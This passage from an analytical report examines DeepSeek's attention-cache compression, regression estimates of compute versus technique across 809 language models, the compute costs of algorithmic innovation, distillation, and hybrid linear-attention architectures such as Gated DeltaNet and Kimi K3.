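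The method adds 6.7% to the time of each stage in the training pipeline. It is one of the few changes in the series that DeepSeek made to strengthen the model rather than to save memory or compute. But V4 differs from V3.2 in so many other ways that the benchmark scores can't show how much the method contributed.

### A cache of 890 bytes

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) takes the compression further by sharing cache entries between layers. Only four of the model's 40 layers store long-range entries, and the later layers in each group reuse them. Three of the four store one entry per pair of tokens, and the fourth stores one per token. An entry and its indexer key take 356 bytes at about four bits per number, so the total is (3 × ½ + 1) × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

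| Design | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention with V3's dimensions | 4 MB | 4,000 GB |
| V1 | 389 KB | 389 GB |
| V3, with latent attention | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 5 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.9 GB |

The older models couldn't handle a million tokens, so their values in the last column are hypothetical. Part of the drop comes from storing numbers with fewer bits.

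V4.1-Flash also treats its first 20 layers as an encoder and the rest as a decoder. The decoder takes its long-range entries from the encoder's output, so nearly all of a prompt can skip the decoder. This almost halves the computation needed to read a prompt, which helps agents that read much more than they write. In the decoder, the first indexer selects at most 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only those. As a result, increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the operations per new token by only a quarter. The design borrows from earlier work by other groups, including a 2024 architecture called YOCO, in which the upper layers reuse the lower layers' cache.

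The shortcuts carry some risk. DeepSeek warns that mistakes in selecting entries could still harm the model in situations it hasn't tested.

Another approach removes the indexer. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) treats attention heads as experts. A router sends each token to a few heads, and each head stores and reads only the tokens it receives. With 8 of 32 heads active, the cache shrinks to a quarter of its usual size and each new token reads about a sixteenth as many entries. The Peking University team tested models with 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the method works at DeepSeek's scale.

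### What the savings bought

The clearest benefit is a lower price. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's off-peak rates are $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.003 per million cached tokens. If an agent reread 500,000 cached tokens 100 times, the rereading would cost $0.15 instead of $7.50.

Longer context was new for DeepSeek, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could already read a million tokens. On MRCR, a test of finding information in texts of that length, V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Gemini's 76.3 but behind Claude's 92.9. V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then declined.

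The architecture contributed to new abilities more indirectly, by reducing the computation needed for the long reasoning that the models learned through training. V4-Pro depends heavily on this reasoning. On a February 2026 mathematics competition, it solved 31.7% of the problems without reasoning and 95.2% at maximum effort. V4 can also keep all of its earlier reasoning during a long task with tools, whereas V3.2 discarded it whenever the user sent a new message. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek found that allowing attempts of up to a million tokens during reinforcement learning kept improving results on very long programming tasks.

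The 437-fold reduction in cache since V1 is larger than most estimates of the Transformer's gain. But its compute-equivalent gain would be very small, because most of the savings come after training, when people use the model.

### How far V4 and V4.1 trailed the frontier

DeepSeek's own tests put V4-Pro close to the best closed models of early 2026.

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
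|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Apex (hard mathematics) | 38.3% | 34.5% | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 57.9% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 75.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 67.9% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |

DeepSeek estimated from its reasoning results that it was three to six months behind the leading models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the gap at about eight months, finding V4-Pro roughly as capable as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In mathematics, V4-Pro came within four points of GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a private set of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages.

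CAISI, as a US agency, isn't a disinterested judge of a Chinese model, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score, which makes a faulty setup less likely. The eight-month figure is probably the better measure of overall ability, since it covers more than reasoning and includes tests that developers could not prepare for.

V4.1-Flash similarly scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above Claude Opus 5's 89.1%, but only 31.2% on the harder version 4.0, where Opus 5 reached 51.8%. DeepSeek concedes that near-equal benchmark scores don't mean its model matches frontier models on the hardest tasks. Franzen reported that early outside evidence pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

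V4.1-Flash was still a large advance on DeepSeek's own models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that it scored higher than V4-Pro on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, at about a quarter of the price per token. An October update brought it closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

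### Whether sparse attention holds these models back

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind closed ones in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Ding says that open-weight models with sparse attention were about six months behind by late 2026, and suspects that their efficient designs explain part of the gap. Ding's figure covers a narrower group of models, so the three figures don't form a clean trend.

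The argument also rests on a proof about a lookup task. The text contains a long table of random bits, followed by several groups of bits. Each group gives one digit of an address, depending on whether it has an odd or even number of ones, and the answer is the table entry at that address. A model has to combine information from the whole text before it can find the right entry. Two layers of full attention can always solve this task. Ding proves that a sparse model with few layers does barely better than guessing if each layer reads too few tokens.

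The same paper shows that a sparse-attention model with L layers, in which each token attends to k others, can solve the task whenever k^(L−1) exceeds the length of the table. With k = 1,024, three layers are enough for a table of a million bits, because 1,024² is about 1.05 million. V4-Pro has about 30 sparse layers, so the proven limit doesn't apply to it at the lengths it accepts. Training might still fail to find the solution, but showing that would take an experiment.

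The timing is also weak evidence, because frontier labs mostly don't publish their attention designs and some may use sparse attention too. Ding accepts that compute and training data also play a role.

### Scarce chips, data and distillation

A popular explanation for DeepSeek's designs is that US export rules, which have limited Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's best chips since 2022, forced it to get more out of each chip. Some of its choices fit this explanation. It tested a faster way of running V4's experts on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and the four-bit format for V4.1's cache doesn't need special hardware.

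But any company that serves long-running agents would want a smaller cache, however many chips it owned. The spread of sparse attention among Chinese developers doesn't show whether chip scarcity led them to adopt it, because they share both the chip restrictions and easy access to DeepSeek's published designs. Scarcity probably made efficiency more urgent, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek pursued efficiency by changing the architecture instead of concentrating on training recipes and smaller models.

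Data seems to explain the benchmark scores better than architecture does. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no new algorithm for post-training and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from that stage to better tasks and training environments. Before post-training, the model matched or beat V4-Pro on several tests of coding and academic knowledge, with a third of the active parameters. DeepSeek credits much of this to its choice of training text, though the new model was also trained on 45 trillion tokens, compared with V4-Pro's 33 trillion. The smaller model still scored lower on factual recall, with 42.3% on SimpleQA-Verified against V4-Pro's 55.2%.

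Distillation has also contributed to DeepSeek's progress, but much of it is from DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trains one model to match the specialists' predictions on answers which that model has written. V4 had more than ten such teachers and V4.1-Flash more than 40. This combines abilities that DeepSeek has already developed, unlike learning from a rival's model, which R1 may have done indirectly. Outsiders can't tell how much learning from rivals' models helped the later models.

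The architecture is a better explanation for DeepSeek's prices than data or distillation, neither of which can explain the 890-byte cache. Data and reasoning training probably account for more of its benchmark results, since a smaller cache doesn't by itself make a model better at mathematics.

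## Large and small developers compared across 809 models

DeepSeek is only one company, so its record can't show whether other small developers are as efficient or whether large labs owe their lead to better techniques. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson looked for general patterns in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 2026). They estimate that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while technique matters much more for small, cheap models. But nearly all the models are Transformers, which limits what the comparison can show about architecture.

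### Separating compute from technique

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and corrected them for random guessing. They converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 2.2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Compute is 6ND, or six operations per parameter per training token. The period effect covers improvements that spread to everyone. The developer effect covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better for their compute, such as private data, a strong teacher model, good engineering or an unpublished architecture. The remainder is specific to each model.

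Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.69 relative to the first, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Developers in the last period therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute than developers in the first to reach the same score.

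The effect for the middle period is 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress between late 2023 and early 2025. That would be surprising, and the margins of error are wide enough that there could have been a moderate gain.

The next table converts the published developer effects and their standard errors into compute factors relative to small developers. A factor of 10 means a company's models perform as if they had used ten times as much compute.

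| Developer | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 0.6–8× |
| Meta | 4.8× | 1–23× |
| Google | 6.2× | 2–19× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0× | 2–22× |
| Anthropic | 8.7× | 0.2–385× |
| OpenAI | 10.5× | 0.2–550× |
| xAI | 13× | 0.2–950× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 9–57× |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | 37–99× |
| Nvidia | 61× | 41–92× |

We can't tell from the data whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek is more efficient than a typical small developer, since all four ranges include 1. These ranges also ignore the uncertainty in the 0.79, so the true ranges are wider.

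The baseline is also odd because many of the "small developers" probably fine-tuned someone else's model and never pretrained one themselves. In the main data source, 770 models derive from only 211 base models, and the study assigns each adapted model the training-text count of its base.

### Compute at the frontier, technique in small models

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down two changes over the period. The best score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The size of the smallest main-developer model scoring at least 15% fell from that of Google's Flan-UL2 to that of Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

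| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (parts rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute rose about 5,000-fold, enough to explain the whole improvement. The individual-model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than is typical of OpenAI's models, whereas Llama 2 70B performed better than is typical of Meta's.

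The 80–90% figure describes the level of performance at the frontier, with compute contributing 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages with a starting point near 10^18 FLOP, but starting at 10^20 FLOP would lower them to about 69% and 85%.

For the small models, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and developer-specific techniques contributed about equally to the drop. When the smaller developers are included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold.

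Small models don't always come from small developers. The two most efficient companies in the data, Microsoft and Nvidia, are among the richest in the world. These results are therefore not clear support for the common picture that small developers refine what large labs discover.

Their advantage also depends partly on larger models. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger network and distilling it, and the study's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the original. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites this as an example of how such data can save compute.

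Models from the same company also vary widely in efficiency. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times more effectively than one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems the ratio is 186, probably because some models specialize in mathematics. Because the gaps within single companies are this large, a large gain in efficiency from one model to the next is weak evidence of a new architecture.

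### Architectural gains counted as compute

If developers had kept using classic LSTMs, the same growth in compute would probably have raised scores much less. The data contain no such comparison, so the regression's compute term includes the Transformer's advantage at scale.

The same problem could affect any newer technique whose benefit grows with compute. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the changes were not statistically significant. The test was too imprecise to rule out a 25% rise, which would matter at frontier budgets.

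Mixture of experts creates a more concrete error. The study estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, which is built on the same base. The study's figure is probably higher because it counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. This makes an architecture that saves compute appear to use more. If all of DeepSeek's models needed the same correction, the company's factor would rise from 2.3× to roughly 40×, close to Microsoft's. Its older dense models don't need it, so the true value is probably lower.

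This error affects the study's main robustness check. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model, with a score of 73.2%, and compute seemed to explain 1.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B. If DeepSeek-V3's training compute is corrected to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compute explains only about 0.5 points. Refitting the whole regression would change this figure somewhat, but technique may have contributed more than compute among open models.

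The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, also looks too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour of GPU time costs at least $1.50 and provides at most about 1.2 × 10^18 useful operations. At those rates the run would have cost nearly $5 billion, but they estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs that year.

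Dividing GPT-4.5's compute by ten reduces the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 2.1 points, which is still most of the 2.5-point rise. The estimated gain of 0.79 points per tenfold increase in compute may also be too high for large models. Among the larger half of the main developers' models, the gain was only 0.47. At that rate, compute would explain about two-thirds of the frontier's rise, though errors in the compute estimates could have made the 0.47 too low. The evidence for compute as the main driver of progress at the closed frontier is therefore reasonably good, but weaker than the 80–90% figure suggests.

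The study also stops just as reasoning models were spreading. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, because the 6ND estimate misses the compute used for reinforcement learning and for long answers. When they added these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

### The cost of finding new ideas

More compute could still give a lab better techniques if only large labs have enough compute for the experiments that produce them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Seven of the 36 are shown here.

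| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | University |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | Company |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | University |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | Company |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | University |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Company |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Company |

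About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100 GPUs. Nine needed almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that it ran faster. But some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. One method for splitting a training run across chips briefly needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

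Small budgets have therefore been enough for many inventions, including the most valuable one on the list. Universities produced seven of the 36 inventions. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations in V3, although Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

However, among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it, so the trend doesn't prove that new ideas require more.

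Barnett's totals also underestimate what was actually spent. They leave out failed experiments, so if a frontier lab tries 50 ideas and keeps one, its spending on the other 49 isn't counted. They also leave out later tests at larger scale and anything closed labs developed and kept secret.

### What a large experiment budget buys

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two Chinese developers, the shares were 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax.

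That left OpenAI about $4.5 billion for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, compared with $189 million for Z.ai and $109 million for MiniMax. Budgets have grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, though that includes running its models for customers.

A hypothetical example shows how the extra experiments can help. Suppose a new kind of layer has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.9× at 10^19 FLOP, so it is slightly worse than the old one, and the gain grows 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain is then 3× at 10^22 FLOP and 10× at 10^25. A team that tests 100 ideas only at 10^19 FLOP uses 10^21 FLOP in all and rejects the new layer. Testing every idea at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would reveal the growing gain but take about 10^24 FLOP,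 roughly a quarter of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

A developer can reduce this cost by taking only the most promising ideas to larger scales. But small tests fail to identify those ideas in this case, so researchers need another reason to expect an idea to improve with scale. The Transformer's designers had one, because processing all positions in parallel suits large clusters of chips.

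Compute also makes up for mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would probably have given interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3. Those results took years longer because the details were hard to get right, and researchers with plenty of compute can succeed despite a poor setting or an imperfect implementation. This would help explain why a frontier lab released the first reasoning model, although DeepSeek could then reproduce the result cheaply.

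Even the largest labs get few attempts at full scale. Greenblatt mentioned GPT-4.5, which people at OpenAI reportedly considered a disappointment, and rumors of other large runs that went badly. He thinks labs have responded partly by training smaller models than they could, to try more ideas. A lab that does this gives up some immediate performance to refine its methods faster, which is close to what people commonly expect of smaller developers.

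*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that frontier labs may prefer proven recipes because a failed idea costs more when the training run is larger, while developers short of compute have more reason to gamble on an unusual design that could save a lot of it. DeepSeek's attention designs fit that account. Still, most of the innovations the paper lists as most notable, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

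### How smaller developers catch up

A smaller developer can build on others' discoveries by reading published research, hiring people who know what worked elsewhere, or training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI points out that these methods narrow the gap only if they help the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, for example, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

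Publication helps both large and small developers. Google's Transformer paper was open to everyone, and large labs read DeepSeek's public reports. Staff also move in both directions, for example between OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, though frontier labs can usually pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for another developer to reproduce it. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months from only a rough description of the architecture. Their system scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, and may have used about half as much compute. Anthropic reportedly reproduced reasoning training about two weeks after OpenAI announced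 o1, though the only evidence for that is word of mouth.

If imitation reduces the number of experiments a company needs, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

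Distillation favors followers more clearly, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from. It also takes relatively little text. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that such a collection could contain 100 billion tokens.

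Distillation has limits, as DeepSeek's distilled models show. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, even the larger version scored nine points below R1. A frontier lab can also restrict access to its best models, and a follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of task.

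Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can make a follower several times more efficient, which would narrow but not close a tenfold compute gap. The compute needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects new frontier abilities to become widely available in under a year. A smaller developer can therefore stay close behind for a long time without ever taking the lead.

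### Whether fast catch-up points to data

Dwarkesh Patel draws a stronger conclusion, that data must be the main driver of progress. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he cites the estimate that open models trail closed ones by only four months. A developer can extract data from a rival's model by asking it questions, but can't extract hyperparameters, training tricks or small architectural changes that way. Patel argues that if those drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

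The argument leaves out other ways techniques spread. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both relied heavily on published innovations, as Barnett's list shows, and a developer can learn an architecture from a paper without querying anyone's model. Distillation also transfers the results of a good method along with the data. R1's answers contain reasoning patterns the model learned through reinforcement learning, and a student model can imitate them without repeating that training. How easily an ability can be copied is therefore little evidence of how the original developer achieved it.

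Greenblatt disagrees that more human expertise explains the gains. A better way to filter web pages is a discovery about methods, which researchers can test on GPUs without hiring experts to write anything. For reinforcement learning, Greenblatt thinks developers have mainly learned which problems to build and how to use AI to build them. Greenblatt guesses that frontier labs spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data.

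Patel replied that spending is a poor guide to importance, since oil makes up only about 1.5% of GDP but the economy would stop without it. That is a fair answer to the point about spending, but not to the point about methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han later accepted that automated researchers could experimentally test many past improvements in datasets.

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, describes frontier research as "making a series of magical tweaks to complex recipes". In this view, a recipe includes everything, even the data, and progress comes from making the parts work together. This fits the large differences in efficiency between models from the same company, although those differences don't show which parts of the recipe matter.

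Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers have stayed a roughly constant distance behind simply because their disadvantage in compute hasn't changed much. If that's right, a larger disadvantage would put them further behind, however easily they could copy data or methods. Epoch AI thinks this could well happen over the next few years, given US export controls and the data centers that American companies are building. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, has already said that the gap may be widening.

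## The search for a successor to the Transformer

Nearly all the models that Mertens and colleagues compared were Transformers, but researchers have built many alternatives. The alternatives used in the largest open models replace most, but not all, of a Transformer's attention layers. In the best controlled test so far, the gain was about 2×.

### What a successor would have to fix

Attention becomes expensive on long texts, in both computation and memory. DeepSeek's sparse and compressed attention reduces both costs without giving attention up.

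A Transformer also has no lasting memory after training. Its parameters stay fixed, and information from a conversation disappears with the cache unless software saves it as text and feeds it back in. Titans, a 2024 design from Google, adds a small network that updates its own parameters as it processes text, to store surprising information. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives, reports good results for Titans, but the version it compares has only 760 million parameters.

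The third weakness is that training takes so much text. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would get through about 10 billion words, thousands of times less.

Most of the work on alternatives addresses the cost of long texts.

### Layers with a fixed-size state

Ordinary attention has to keep every earlier key and value because softmax compares each new query with all of them. Without softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of v(k · q) over the earlier tokens. That sum equals Sq, where the matrix S is the sum of vkᵀ over the same tokens, so the network can update S as it reads and discard the keys and values. This is called linear attention, and S stays the same size however long the text gets.

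Most versions also let old content fade. In the notation of *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the update is

S_t = γ · S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Lightning Attention, which MiniMax has used, fixes the decay factor γ for each head. With γ at 0.99, a token's contribution halves after 69 more tokens. Mamba-2 instead computes γ from the current token, so the network can keep some content and discard the rest. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, a class whose mathematics comes from control theory, but it differs from linear attention mainly in how past content decays.

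An LSTM passes its old state through nonlinear functions, so a chip must compute the steps in order. Because the update above is linear in S, a chip can process long stretches of training text in parallel.

Gated DeltaNet, the version that has spread furthest in large models, corrects the state instead of only adding to it:

S_t = α S_(t−1) + β (v_t − α S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The term in brackets, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the prediction error, is the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. If the state returns 5 for some key and the text now links that key to 3, plain linear attention adds the two and later returns 8. With α and β at 1, Gated DeltaNet adds the difference, −2, and later returns 3.

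All these layers are weak at exact recall. In Qwen3.5, a 2026 model from Alibaba, each state is a 128 × 128 matrix. It can keep at most 128 keys fully separate, because a 128-dimensional space has only 128 mutually perpendicular directions. A text with thousands of names and phone numbers will overload it, whereas attention can look up any of them.

The state has an advantage in tasks where each step changes the situation, such as following a variable through a program. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) increases this advantage by doubling β, which multiplies the part of the state along the current key by a number between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. A token can then flip the sign of a stored value, and a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably track many such flips in a long text. Fichtl and colleagues conclude that alternatives are no more expressive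 than Transformers in theory. That holds for state-space models such as Mamba, but apparently not for this version of Gated DeltaNet.

### A controlled test with 7 billion parameters

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Ai2, also ran one of the few large tests in which little besides the architecture changed. They followed the recipe of Olmo 3, a Transformer with about 7 billion parameters, but replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both models trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

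The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 2× and 1.5×. After further training on selected data, it led by 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro and roughly tied on a held-out programming test. With a context of 32,000 tokens, one of its recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte, compared with 128 megabytes for a full-attention layer that shares keys and values among its heads.

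The comparison slightly overstates the hybrid's advantage. The hybrid replaced sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to the 4,096 most recent tokens, so the baseline had already given up full attention in those layers. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the two models used different methods to extend their context. With the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

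It is also unclear how the gain changes with scale. Merrill and colleagues found in smaller controlled runs that hybrids scale more efficiently than Transformers. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) found the reverse for a related design in very small models. It compared DeltaNet with softmax attention on perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. DeltaNet's lead shrank from 2.79 to 2.55 and then 1.12 as the layers got wider, and at the greatest width softmax was ahead by 0.10. The two designs differ too much for either result to refute the other. The 7-billion-parameter run is more relevant to large models because it shows that a gain can persist well beyond very small models.

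### Hybrids in use

Several large models now combine the two kinds of layer.

| Model | Total parameters | Layers with a fixed-size state | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 456 billion | 7 of every 8 | 1 of every 8, full |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 45 | 15, full |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 | 11, sparse |
| Qwen3.8 (largest) | 2.4 trillion | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4, full |
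| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24, full |

The model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 describes a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, repeated 15 times. With so few attention layers, each one matters more. Softmax attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. According to *What Broke & Why*, that token absorbed 46.7% of the attention. The share fell to 4.8% after Qwen's developers added a gate that lets a head reduce its output.

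The Chinese company Moonshot tested its own linear-attention hybrid in a 48-billion-parameter model. Its report, *Kimi Linear*, describes a more finely controlled form of forgetting and claims that the model is the first linear-attention hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot then used the design in its flagship model, K3. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, with nearly 60 times as many parameters. K3 also drops rotary position encoding altogether, presumably because layers that process tokens in order already track their positions.

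K3 is the best evidence that a mostly recurrent model can get close to the frontier. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) reports that it scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.1 for the next open-weight model. These scores don't show how much the architecture contributed. Moonshot's announcement (Kimi, 2026) attributes a gain of about 2.5× in scaling efficiency over the previous model, Kimi K2, to the combination of new layers, sparser experts, a refined training recipe and better data. The new attention layers alone must account for less than that, unless some of the other changes reduced efficiency.

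For a survey in October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked the Chatbot Arena leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes. No model in the top ten was known to use an alternative architecture, and only MiniMax-Text-01 had made a single appearance in a top 30. By May 2026 they had updated the survey to say that hybrids had reached the top 5 for web development and the top 20 for text. However, their examples, such as Google's Gemma 4, mix full attention with windowed, sparse or compressed attention and have no recurrent layers, so they are still Transformers in the ordinary sense.

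*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equally broad definition of a hybrid. It counts no hybrids among six model releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from 2026. It also lists eleven of the strongest open-weight models of September 2026. Five of them, all from Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu AI, have layers with a fixed-size state. All eleven keep some way of looking up individual tokens. Whether the leading closed models do too isn't public.

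Recurrent layers may not be the best layers to combine with full attention. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) argues for plain sliding-window attention instead. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that mixing sliding-window and full-attention layers matched or beat using full attention alone throughout, once each head could attend to nothing.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

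MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then abandoned it. Its Text-01 model, released in January 2025, used Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers. M2, released that October, went back to full attention in all 62 layers.

Sun, who led the pretraining of M2, explains the reversal in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* In small models, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts from different places. The team devised a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but couldn't tell whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Checking would have taken a great deal of compute, which Sun finds ironic because the hybrid was meant to save compute.

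Speed was also a problem. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but the software was immature, the state needed high numerical precision, and it was hard to reuse stored computation across requests that began with the same text. These obstacles looked solvable to Sun, and Moonshot has since written software for the reuse problem.

MiniMax published numbers only for a different experiment, in which it tried sliding windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the two versions after pretraining:

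| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
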